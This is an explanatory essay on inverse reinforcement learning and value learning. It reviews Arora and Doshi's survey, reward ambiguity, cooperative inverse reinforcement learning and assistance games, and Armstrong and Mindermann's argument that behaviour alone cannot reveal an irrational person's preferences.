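# Arora and Doshi's survey of inverse reinforcement learning and what it means for AI value learning

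## What does Arora and Doshi's survey say about inferring preferences from behaviour?

Value learning is the proposal that an AI system should learn human values or preferences from evidence instead of starting from a fixed objective. Its best-known advocate is the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to *Inverse RL*, a set of TU Berlin lecture slides, Russell argues that the standard way to build AI is to give a machine an objective to maximise, but people are bad at defining objectives, so the machine should start out very uncertain about what people want and infer it from their behaviour. One of the main technical sources for this idea is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives IRL as an example of alignment work that assumes, among other things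 about preferences, that a system aligned with a person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as it can. Davey (2018), in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, describes researchers using IRL to teach machines human values, but warns that behaviour doesn't always reflect those values.

*A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) reviews about two decades of IRL research. Saurabh Arora and Prashant Doshi, who work in robotics at the University of Georgia, submitted it to the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in October 2017, posted a preprint in June 2018 and published the final version in 2021. A Toyota research institute and a US National Science Foundation programme helped fund the survey. In *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2018), a simulated robot with a partial view of a patrol infers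 the patrollers' preferences and tries to slip past unseen. *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Learned Observation Model* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2023) addresses robots with noisy perception. Doshi's University of Georgia staff page, *Prashant Doshi*, describes trials of collaborative robots in Georgia's onion sheds.

The survey never mentions value alignment. In a 2023 doctoral dissertation, *Framework and Algorithms for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Imperfect Observations*, Arora justifies IRL by the difficulty of writing reward functions for practical tasks and plans future work on better robot learning. Arora appears to have published no view on alignment anywhere else. Any lesson the survey holds for human values therefore has to come from its technical content.

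### From a merging car to a reward function

Arora and Doshi explain the problem through a car merging onto a congested freeway. Car A is already in the lane. Car B is on the ramp and has to reach the end of the merging lane after A does. To describe B's driving they use a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice with five parts: states (where the cars are and how fast they are going), actions (brake, slow down, accelerate gently), transition probabilities (how likely each next state is after a given action), a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward function gives a number to each state or action and represents what the agent prefers. A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state, and its value is the reward the agent can expect to collect by following it:

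V(s₀) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …]

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy that collects the most reward, so someone has to write the reward function first. For car B, a designer might give +1 to any action near the junction that brings B's speed closer to A's, and −1 to any action that increases the difference in speed. This reward function doesn't account for keeping a safe distance behind A or leaving enough room for the car behind, and adding each of these requires another round of tuning.

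IRL infers a reward function from observed behaviour. For example, a learner can use existing recordings of real drivers on freeway ramps to look for a reward function that makes sense of the drivers' choices. In the survey's formal definition, the learner has an MDP without its reward function, plus either the observed agent's policy or a set of recorded trajectories (sequences of states and actions), and must find the reward function that best explains the policy or trajectories. Arora and Doshi follow the field's convention of calling the observed agent the expert, regardless of its skill.

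Most methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …, so the learner only has to find the weights. In one of the patrols in Arora's dissertation, just six weights describe all of the patrolling robot's preferences. The first feature is whether the robot changed its position on the grid, and the other five are whether it turned around in each of five stretches of hallway. The weights (0.57, 0, 0, 0, 0.43, 0) make the robot keep moving and turn back in one particular stretch.

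Many IRL methods, on Arora and Doshi's account, follow a template of five steps:

1. Model the expert's behaviour as the solution of an MDP whose reward function is unknown.
2. Start from a guess at the reward, for instance a set of feature weights.
3. Solve the MDP for that guess, to get the policy that an agent with this reward would follow.
4. Adjust the guess to shrink the gap between that policy and the expert's behaviour.
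5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the gap is small enough.

The loop only compares the behaviour that the guessed reward would produce with the behaviour observed. The learner can't check its guess against the true reward, which is a problem because more than one reward function can explain the same behaviour.

### Reward ambiguity and the four families

Arora and colleagues state that infinitely many reward functions fit any given behaviour. This problem, called reward ambiguity, arises even when the expert being observed is perfectly rational. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because every policy then has the same value. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. A handful of recordings also covers only some of the states, and rewards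 can differ freely in the others as long as the recorded choices remain optimal.

Arora and Doshi sort the foundational methods into four families, which break the tie in different ways.

Margin methods look for the reward under which the expert's behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Ng and Russell's version takes the expert's whole policy as input. It calculates the difference in value between the expert's action and the next-best one in each state, then maximises the sum of these differences while keeping the rewards small. The all-zero reward has a margin of zero, so it scores lower than any reward that makes the expert's actions strictly better. But researchers choose to favour a wide margin, and a real driver may be close to indifferent between two gaps in the traffic. Arora and Doshi say that margin methods bias the learned reward, and that some early ones could produce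 a policy that gives zero probability to actions the expert had taken.

A later pair of margin methods, from Pieter Abbeel and Ng, needs only recordings of the expert's behaviour. They tune the weights until the learner's policy produces the same average feature counts as the expert's trajectories, such as the amount of hard braking and the number of close approaches. The amount of data required depends on the number of features, not the number of states, which is a practical advantage. But Abbeel and Ng noted that matching the counts may not recover an accurate reward.

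Entropy methods are meant to avoid the bias by assuming as little as possible. In the best-known one, by Brian Ziebart and colleagues, the learner picks the highest-entropy (most spread-out) probability distribution over trajectories that reproduces the expert's average feature counts. A trajectory's probability is then proportional to exp(w·φ), where w·φ is its total reward. Setting all the weights w to zero makes every trajectory equally likely, so the data rule out the all-zero reward unless the expert was in effect driving at random. The method still returns a single reward function, no matter how many others would have led to the same driving.

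Bayesian methods keep a probability for every candidate instead. The learner begins with a prior over reward functions, works out how likely the observed choices would be under each one, and updates. The usual likelihood is the Boltzmann distribution, in which the expert picks an action with probability proportional to exp(βQ). Here Q is the value of taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards, and β controls how reliably the expert picks the better action. An expert like this is Boltzmann-rational: cheap mistakes are common and expensive ones rare. (People whose mistakes follow a pattern are a harder case.)

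For example, suppose an expert chooses between left and right. Under one candidate reward, left is worth 1 and right is worth 0; under the other, the values are reversed. The learner starts by giving each candidate a probability of 50%. With β = 2, the expert takes the better action with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. If the expert goes left once, the learner updates the probability of the left-favouring reward to 88%. Each further left choice multiplies the odds by e², about 7.4, so a second raises the probability to 98.2% and a third to 99.75%.

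We can add the degenerate all-zero reward as a candidate and give each of the three a prior of one third. An expert with no preference goes left half the time, so three lefts in a row have a probability of 0.125, compared with 0.68 under the left-favouring reward and 0.002 under its opposite. After seeing them, the learner assigns 84% probability to the left-favouring reward and 15% to the all-zero reward. After ten lefts, the all-zero reward's probability is about 0.3%. Further lefts would keep lowering it, but never to zero.

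No amount of data can distinguish between some other candidate rewards. A reward that makes left worth 101 and right worth 100 predicts exactly the same choices as the one that makes them worth 1 and 0, because only the difference between the two values affects the probabilities. Doubling all the rewards and halving β also leaves the predictions unchanged. How the learner ranks such candidates against each other depends only on the prior, however much behaviour it observes.

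The survey has a slip that affects this example. Equation 16, the Boltzmann likelihood, divides Q by β, but according to the accompanying text, a lower β means more random choices, which fits multiplication. The survey's table of notation lists β as a temperature, which fits division, but its later formula for maximum likelihood multiplies. The example here also multiplies, and dividing instead would change the 88% to 62%.

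The Bayesian approach also shows where the learner is unsure. Manuel Lopes and colleagues used this to let the learner ask the expert for extra demonstrations in the states where the best action varies most across the likely rewards. The expert in their method provides demonstrations on request but has no stake in how well the learner does, unlike the human in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

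Classification and regression methods treat inverse reinforcement learning as ordinary supervised learning. One of them takes each state as an input and the expert's action there as the correct label, and scores every action by its value under the current weights. All-zero weights give every action the same score, so they can't pick out the right label. Daniel Brown and colleagues instead trained a neural network on trajectories ranked from worse to better, so that the better of any two gets the higher total reward. The expert then doesn't have to be optimal, and in simulated tasks the resulting policies outperformed the demonstrator. Arora and Doshi leave these methods out of their discussion of ambiguity, and it isn't obvious that the methods have a distinctive answer to it, because a classifier that gets every label right has found one reward that works, and others may work too.

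Arora and Doshi conclude that the methods, taken together, have "significantly" mitigated reward ambiguity, and they count this as a key milestone for the field. That seems right for degenerate answers like the all-zero reward, but generous for ambiguity as a whole. Most of the progress consists of good rules for choosing among rewards that fit equally well, and these rules don't guarantee finding the expert's own reward. In their closing pages, Arora and Doshi also write that reward ambiguity "significantly limits learning accuracy". They describe a case in which the learned policy and the expert's policy were about equally good under the true reward but differed in value under the learned one, so the learner had picked up the behaviour but a different set of preferences.

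### How to tell whether the learner got it right

The left-or-right example also shows why accuracy is hard to measure. Comparing rewards directly is misleading, because a learner that arrives at values of 101 and 100 is off by 100 on each but will still act perfectly. Comparing policies state by state can hide a serious error. A policy that matches the expert's everywhere except in the one state where car B has to brake would look almost perfect.

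Arora and Doshi suggest measuring the inverse learning error (ILE), which is the difference between the value of the expert's policy and the value of the learned policy, both calculated under the true reward. ILE is closely related to regret, the value lost by following one policy instead of the best one. Missing the crucial braking state now produces a large error, while adding 100 to every learned reward produces none. Calculating ILE requires knowing the true reward, so it works only in tests where the researchers wrote that reward themselves.

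Arora ran into this limit in the dissertation. No true reward was available for video of a person sorting onions, so Arora calculated an "empirical" ILE using the learned reward instead. This measures how well the learned policy does as judged by the learned reward, so it can't be used to detect errors in that reward. Any attempt to infer a real person's preferences would have the same problem.

Generalisation is the second challenge on the survey's list, and also one of the best arguments for IRL. A policy copied from car B may be useless on a wetter road, whereas a preference for safe gaps carries over. Russell made this argument when he introduced IRL in 1998. But the recordings cover only some of the states, and the learned reward has to be right in the others too. Researchers can check this in one way by holding back some demonstrations and testing whether the learned policy predicts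 them. Some newer methods are designed specifically for transfer. Adversarial IRL, for example, is designed to learn a reward that doesn't depend on the transition probabilities of the environment where the expert was recorded.

The learner also usually needs prior knowledge of which features matter and how the world responds to each action, and mistakes in either affect the learned reward. Arora and Doshi reproduce an example from work on driving over rough terrain by the Carnegie Mellon roboticist David Silver and colleagues, in which a demonstrator takes a wide route around some grass. Given the available features, cutting through the grass always carries a lower penalty, so no planner would produce the demonstrated path. A method that assumes the demonstrator was optimal responds by lowering the penalty for grass, which causes errors on other routes. Silver and colleagues found a correction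 that reduces the damage. Other methods allow for noise or build new features out of simpler ones, but Arora and Doshi knew of none explicitly designed to reduce the dependence on choosing the right features.

### Computational cost and scale

The remaining challenge is the amount of computation required, most of it in step 3 of the template, which solves a whole MDP on each pass through the loop. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state, so ten variables with ten settings each make ten billion states. Larger problems also require more demonstrations.

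Arora and Doshi call it a "particularly egregious shortcoming" that existing methods don't scale reasonably beyond a few dozen states or ten actions, which confines IRL mainly to toy problems. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the survey. They report earlier that maximum entropy IRL had handled an MDP with thousands of states and actions, with the help of approximations, and they review several methods for continuous state spaces, which have infinitely many states. They are probably criticising methods that solve the MDP in full on every iteration. As a judgement of the whole field, the criticism was too pessimistic even in 2021.

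It is certainly out of date now. The onion-sorting videos in Arora's dissertation have a continuous state with 64 dimensions, covering the positions of the arm, the onions and the bin, and a neural network learned the reward. By 2025 the idea was being applied to large language models: van der Schaar and Sun (2025) taught a tutorial on aligning these models from an IRL perspective, with neural reward models built from human data. A state in that setting is all the text so far, and there are too many possible states to list. The learning problem has also changed, since the human data are often judgements about which of two answers is better, while the survey's methods mostly start from demonstrations. The reward is still ambiguous at this scale, though, because adding 100 to every score a reward model gives to answers to the same question leaves every comparison unchanged.

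## How does cooperative inverse reinforcement learning change the problem?

In Arora and Doshi's definition, the expert performs a task while the learner watches. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) gives two reasons why this is a poor way to build a helpful robot. The first is that the robot shouldn't adopt the human's reward function as its own. A person's behaviour may reveal a desire for coffee, but the robot shouldn't want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximising the human's reward and letting it learn what that reward is. The second, harder problem is that someone who just makes coffee efficiently while the robot watches is a bad teacher. It would be better to explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is and let it make a few bad cups, but standard IRL doesn't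 allow for any of this.

Their alternative is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a game between a human and a robot that later papers usually call an assistance game. It has the same parts as an MDP, except that both players act and the next state depends on both actions. The reward function is R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H is the human's action, a_R is the robot's, and θ encodes what the human wants. At the start, θ is drawn from a prior distribution that both players know, but only the human sees its value. At each step, both players see the state, act, observe each other's action and receive the same reward. This shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though neither is specified as a goal.

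A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that together collect the most reward. Problems with two players who hold private information are generally extremely hard, but here the only private information is θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a partially observable MDP (POMDP), a single-agent problem in which the agent can't see the whole state and acts on a probability distribution over the possibilities, called its belief. The single agent is a hypothetical coordinator who doesn't know θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule that lists an action for every possible θ. The human takes the action listed for the true θ, and the coordinator sees it and updates the belief. An optimal robot therefore needs to track only the current state and its belief about θ. The reduction assumes that both players follow a policy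 pair agreed in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit is infeasible with real people.

### Paperclips and staples

Apprenticeship learning, in which a human demonstrates a task and a robot later does it alone, is a special case of CIRL. The human and robot take turns in a learning phase, and then only the robot acts in a deployment phase. The robot learns nothing more during deployment, so the best it can do is maximise reward for the average θ under its belief. If the human demonstrates as an expert would, taking the best action and ignoring the robot, the robot's best response is to run classical IRL on the demonstration and then maximise reward for that average θ. But demonstrating this way isn't always the best policy for the human.

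Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this with a small game in which a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot starts out treating all values of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. A human who maximises only the first step makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot infers that θ is above 0.5, with an average of 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8, for a total of 47.84. If the human makes one of each instead, the first step is worth only 1, but the robot infers that the human is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51.

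To find out when this pays, compare the totals for each opening move, given that the robot answers two of a kind with 90 of that kind and one of each with 50 of each:

- two paperclips: 2θ + 90θ = 92θ
- one of each: 1 + 50 = 51
- two staples: 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ)

One of each beats two paperclips when θ is below 51/92 (0.554) and beats two staples when θ is above 41/92 (0.446). The robot's responses are still the best ones when the human chooses this way. After one of each, the average θ is 0.5, so 50 of each is worth 50 and 90 of either is worth 45. After two paperclips, the average is 0.777, so 90 paperclips are worth about 70.

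The expert demonstrator, by contrast, makes one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. But teaching helps only slightly in this game. It changes the human's choice for only 11% of the values of θ and raises the average total from 69 to about 69.3.

The same paper tests teaching on a larger problem, with simulated humans. The setting is a grid on which the reward at each location is a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features. For the first half of an episode, the human steers from the middle of the map while the robot watches. The robot then starts from a random location and acts alone, using a reward learned with maximum entropy IRL. One simulated human demonstrates as an expert. The other picks the path τ that maximises

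φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

where φ(τ) is the path's feature counts, φ_θ is the counts the robot would expect to see under the true θ, and η sets how much reward the human will give up to teach. Both humans demonstrated the same 500 randomly drawn reward functions for each number of features.

The teaching human did better than the expert on all three measures: the robot's regret, the distance between the learned and true rewards, and the difference between the behaviour each reward predicts (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 throughout). In the paper's illustrated example, the expert goes straight to the highest reward and stays there, so the robot learns little except where the peak is. The teacher visits both areas of high reward. A follow-up varied how rational the robot expected the human to be. Regret was lowest in the middle of the range, because a robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing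 from it, and one that expects perfect behaviour can't distinguish between the many values of θ that predict the same path. These results favour teaching, but the simulated teacher knew which algorithm the robot was running, and most people wouldn't.

### How CIRL differs from the survey's problem

| | IRL as the survey defines it | CIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The learner passively receives a policy or recordings | Both players act in the same world and respond to each other |
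| The observed agent | An expert acting for itself | A human who may give up some reward to teach |
| Use of the learned reward | The learner can adopt it as its own | The robot uses it to serve the human |
| Result | One reward function that best explains the behaviour | A belief about θ that can change with every human action |

Some of these differences are matters of degree, since Bayesian IRL also produces a belief and a CIRL robot no longer learns in the deployment phase. The difference in purpose is clearer. Two of the systems among the survey's applications are not designed to help the agent they learned from. One is a helicopter controller that adopts a pilot's preferences across 24 features, and the other is a robot that learns patrollers' preferences in order to get past them.

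Arora and Doshi don't discuss CIRL, although it appeared in 2016, two years before the survey's preprint. The closest topic they cover is active learning, as in Lopes and colleagues' method of asking the expert for extra demonstrations. Arora and Doshi value this approach because it needs fewer demonstrations, though it requires interaction with the expert. But the expert still answers each request by simply doing the task well.

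Some later work studies settings between standard and cooperative IRL. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) considers a learner that commits to a policy at the start of each episode, for instance by deciding which doors in a maze to unlock. The human knows where the target is and plans a route through the resulting maze. The learner chose mazes in which the human's route would reveal more about the reward, which let it estimate the reward much better than standard IRL did. The human shares the learner's reward but only responds to the maze and doesn't try to teach.

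### The robot's model of the human

The main objection to CIRL is that the robot depends on a correct model of the human. Choosing one of each means "nearly indifferent" only if the human is teaching, and not if they just like variety. Carroll (2018), in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, argues that every alignment method makes some errors in modeling the human, but that these errors matter more for some methods than for others. CIRL looks vulnerable to such errors, since its original solution is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational and follows the matching half of the policy pair.

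Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) offer a partial reply in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method began as a way to reduce computation. The coordinator in the POMDP has to consider every rule the human might follow, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of possible θ. If θ could take ten values in the paperclip game, the coordinator would have 3¹⁰ × 3 = 177,147 options at the first step. But the human knows θ, so for any plan the robot might follow, the algorithm can work out directly what the human would do. It then has to search only the robot's own three actions. In a cooking game where the robot doesn't know which of three recipes the human wants, this cut the solution time from 395 seconds to 0.11. The old method ran out of memory with four or more recipes, while the new one solved the game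 with six in about 0.3 seconds.

The same step relaxes the assumption of rationality. The algorithm requires only the probability that the human will take each action, given the action's value after accounting for the robot's future responses. The human can therefore be Boltzmann-rational, or make mistakes according to some other formula. But the designer still has to supply the formula, and the method can't detect whether it's wrong.

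Malik and colleagues also tested what happens when the robot's model doesn't match the human. With four recipes, simulated humans who taught the robot got the right meal more than 90% of the time on average, even when their choices were noisy. Humans who acted as if alone got it about 70% of the time if they were rational and 40% if they were noisy. When the human was noisy and acted as if alone, a robot with the correct model succeeded in 48% of trials, and robots with other models succeeded in 36% to 41%. In this test, whether the human taught mattered more than whether the robot had the right model, but the simulated humans were of only a few kinds, all near-rational.

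The same paper provides little evidence on whether real people teach. In a pilot study, 12 people, most with a technical background, cooked with both a CIRL robot and an IRL robot. Ten of the 12 preferred the CIRL robot, but it was clearly better only in the hardest version of the task, which had five recipes. The experimenters had told the participants which robot expected teaching.

A more recent reply is that a robot is easier to correct if it expects the human to teach it. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a human and a robot building a shape from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human and then the robot will each add one. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the human wants A but the robot starts out 80% sure of B. If the robot uses ordinary IRL, a block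 at the side raises its probability for A only to one third, because someone building B might have started there too. The robot then puts its own block on top and completes B. Starting on top would make the robot certain of B, so the human has no way to get A. A robot that expects teaching reasons that a human who wanted B would have started on top, so it takes a block at the side to mean A and builds A whatever its prior was.

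Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this responsiveness gives the human more control regardless of how accurate the robot's model is. Their own example suggests a limit to that if the human isn't teaching and, when building B, starts at the side half the time. If the robot's 80% prior on B is accurate, the IRL robot always builds B and is right 80% of the time. The robot that expects teaching is right whenever the human wants A but only half the time when the human wants B, or 60% overall. With a human who does teach, it is always right. So the objection still stands, at least for people who don't behave as the robot expects.

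### From cooking to Minecraft and language models

Until recently, assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) scaled them up to a building task based on the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The human sees the plan of a house, and the assistant has to help build it without seeing the plan. Both players gain one point for each block they correctly place or remove and lose one for each mistake.

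A standard reinforcement learning algorithm barely helped, because it got so much noisy feedback early on that it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero instead separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by searching through possible sequences of moves. That kind of search requires the reward and the other player's next move, and in an assistance game both depend on the hidden goal. AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict both, including which type of block belongs at each location, and uses the predictions in its search.

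Laidlaw and colleagues still needed a model of the human to train the assistant with, so they compared eight. A model close to Boltzmann rationality, the standard choice in IRL, was the worst at predicting what real people did. It finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while people finished 25%. The model they chose, which combines search with imitation of recorded human play, closely matched people's speed. The recordings came from only five people over 18 episodes.

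With this simulated human, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, as in the first stage of training a chatbot, built 3% and saved about four actions. Real people then built the same house alone, with each assistant, and with an expert human helper, in random order after a practice round. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7, and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that it learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove the others. This experiment is the best evidence so far that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant for real people, although the goals were all houses and the reward was easy to compute.

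*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, again including Russell, studies a human and an assistant who repeatedly play a short game while the human's preferences change. It gives the first efficient learning algorithms with a performance guarantee. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false. The guarantee requires the human to follow a prescribed algorithm too, so the approach still depends on how people actually behave.

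Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way, with chat messages as actions and a description of the user's task as the hidden θ. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) build a similar assistant without any extra training. Their system, REVOIR, uses a language model to guess several things the user might want and weights the guesses by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question, estimates how much better its next action would be with that answer, and asks only if the improvement is worth the user's time. On a household planning task, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could correct a wrong answer afterwards with little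 effort, REVOIR often acted without asking.

The users in these tests were language models. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made the test harder by giving REVOIR a different model of the user from the one it faced, but both were simulations. The old objection about the model of the human therefore applies to chatbots too. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) identifies simulators as a source of error in training, because the user's reactions determine what the assistant sees next. An assistant trained with a simulator learns to deal with the simulator's reactions, which may differ from a person's.

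*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes an assistant that doesn't infer the human's goal. It learns to write the predictable parts of a text or program, such as boilerplate code, and then stops, leaving the human to make the choices that are hard to predict. This rules out the kind of help AssistanceZero gave when it worked out the shape of a roof and finished it while the human built another part of the house.

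## Can these methods recover the preferences of an irrational person?

Every method so far makes an assumption about how people act on their preferences: that they pick the best action, that they usually pick it, or that they pick the one that teaches the robot most. Real people also procrastinate, misjudge odds and give in to temptation, often in regular patterns. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017, published at NeurIPS 2018), Armstrong and Mindermann ask what a learner can infer about someone's preferences when that person's degree of rationality is unknown. They conclude that behaviour alone can't rule out any preferences, and that favouring simple explanations doesn't fix this. The first claim is a theorem with a one-line proof, while the second is part proof and part conjecture.

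### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, so the person's policy is π = p(R), and p contains all of the person's rationality and biases. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume the learner knows the whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible state. Further observation can't add anything, so the learner only has to split π into p and R.

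Suppose Sam orders dessert every evening. Sam may love dessert and be choosing well, or may want to lose weight and have little willpower. The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward R, there is some planner p for which p(R) = π. To prove it, take the planner that produces π whatever reward it receives. Sam's behaviour is therefore compatible with any preference, even a wish never to see dessert again. Asking Sam doesn't solve the problem, because the answer is also behaviour, and the learner would need to assume something about how Sam's answers relate to Sam's wishes.

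This is worse than ordinary reward ambiguity, much of which a learner could resolve by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments. When the planner is unknown, extra environments don't necessarily help.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that the possible damage is large. Whatever policy a robot follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the worst regret possible. Suppose that under some reward R the best policy earns 10 and the worst earns −6, so the worst possible regret is 16. Under the opposite reward, −R, the best policy earns 6 and the worst earns −10. A robot whose policy earns 3 under R has a regret of 7 if R is the true reward and 9 if −R is. The two regrets add up to 16 for every policy, so one of them is always at least 8. If the robot can't rule out either reward, it can't guarantee a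 regret below 8. This bound covers only the worst case and doesn't make −R likely.

### Does Occam's razor help?

Scientists also face endless theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simple ones. The obvious reply to the theorem is that "Sam likes dessert" is simpler than "Sam hates dessert but has a planner that ignores this". Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They then give three degenerate explanations that fit any policy π and are nearly as short as any explanation can be:

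- The indifferent planner with a reward of zero everywhere. Sam wants nothing and simply does what Sam does.
- The greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else. Sam is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what Sam already does.
- The anti-greedy planner, which always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function. Sam hates every one of these actions and unfailingly picks the worst.

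A robot serving the first Sam would have no reason to do anything. One serving the second would help Sam repeat every mistake, and one serving the third would try to prevent everything Sam now does.

Each of the three degenerate pairs is at most slightly longer than the shortest planner-reward pair that fits Sam's policy. Applying the shortest pair's planner to its reward produces the policy and takes only a few extra lines of code, and a few more lines turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. Measuring running time as well as length doesn't exclude them either, although for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs this result requires a planner that can read the reward function's source code.

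A similar argument applies to the true pair (p, R) and its mirror image (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that flips the sign of any reward it receives and then plans as p would. The two sign changes cancel, so both pairs produce the same policy. The sign changes add very little code, so the programs for the two pairs are almost the same length.

These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for Sam's true planner and reward, and every other pair takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by assuming a "reasonable" language, one in which the few operations used above are short to write. Under that assumption, they prove their propositions about the degenerate and mirror-image pairs. But they call the less precise versions "semi-formal", and defining a reasonable language is a long-standing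 open problem.

Being nearly the shortest also isn't the same as being the shortest. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of length halves an explanation's probability, so a true pair that was 20 bits shorter than a degenerate one would be about a million times as probable. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need a further claim, that the true pair is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. They state this as a conjecture and give three arguments for it:

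- A true account of someone's biases contains a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The planner has to get all such differences right.
- People disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and participants in a study of a famous decision puzzle disagreed about the rational answer. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Picking one account of Sam's rationality therefore takes information that Sam's behaviour doesn't contain.
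- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to preferences for a very long time and haven't found one.

None of these quite establishes the conjecture. They show that the true pair is complex, but Sam's behaviour is complex too, and Sam's actual wants and habits of thought might be its shortest explanation. A search that tried shorter explanations first would then find the true pair before the degenerate ones. The argument might also prove too much, since similar reasoning would make Occam's razor useless in physics, which few people believe. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and degenerate explanations exist there as well, such as an empty void with a law that lists everything that ever happens.

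The best answer is that physics and value learning have different goals. Physicists mainly want to predict events, and simplicity may well help predict Sam's behaviour too. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong distinguishes modelling people to predict them from modelling them to find out what to maximise. All the pairs above make the same predictions, but a robot would do very different things depending on which pair it used. This doesn't prove the conjecture, which seems plausible but open. Even if the conjecture is false, the mirror image is a problem, because code that looks for the smallest value is about as long as code that looks for the largest, so the true pair isn't obviously the shorter of the two.

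### An agent who always gets it backwards

The Bayesian example from the first section shows what the mirror image does to a learner. Let "left" mean that Sam orders dessert and "right" that Sam skips it. Under the original hypothesis, dessert is worth 1, skipping it is worth 0 and β is 2, so Sam orders dessert 88% of the time. Now add a Sam for whom skipping is worth 1, dessert is worth 0 and β is −2. A negative β makes worse actions more likely. This Sam orders dessert with probability

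e⁰/(e⁰ + e⁻²) = 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 88%

The two hypotheses give the same probability to every possible record of Sam's evenings. Suppose the learner starts by giving a probability of one third to each of them and to a third hypothesis, that Sam prefers to skip dessert and has β = 2. After three desserts, the third hypothesis has a probability of about 0.1%, and the other two have just under 50% each. Those two would still be equal after a million desserts. A robot choosing for Sam would expect a value of about 0.5 from either option, so it would have no reason to prefer one.

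We could start the perverse hypothesis at one in a million instead, and its odds against the original would stay there. That would be sensible, since people who reliably do the opposite of what they want are presumably rare. But the low number has to come from us, as no observation of Sam supports it. (When choices have later consequences, changing the sign of β isn't quite enough. The mirror-image agent has to flip the reward before it plans, as −p does.)

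### The survey's noisy experts

Arora and Doshi define the standard problem with an expert who follows an optimal policy. They attribute departures from that policy to noisy sensing or suboptimal actions, and treat them mainly as perturbations of good behaviour. In a maximum likelihood method by Monica Babes-Vroman and colleagues, the designer can change β when the demonstrations look noisy. Margin methods can include slack variables, which let the expert's behaviour fall somewhat short of the best alternative. For helicopter flight, Adam Coates and colleagues learned a model of the intended trajectory from noisy demonstrations and used it to generate a clean one. Kyriacos Shiarlis and colleagues also used some demonstrations that failed to complete the task.

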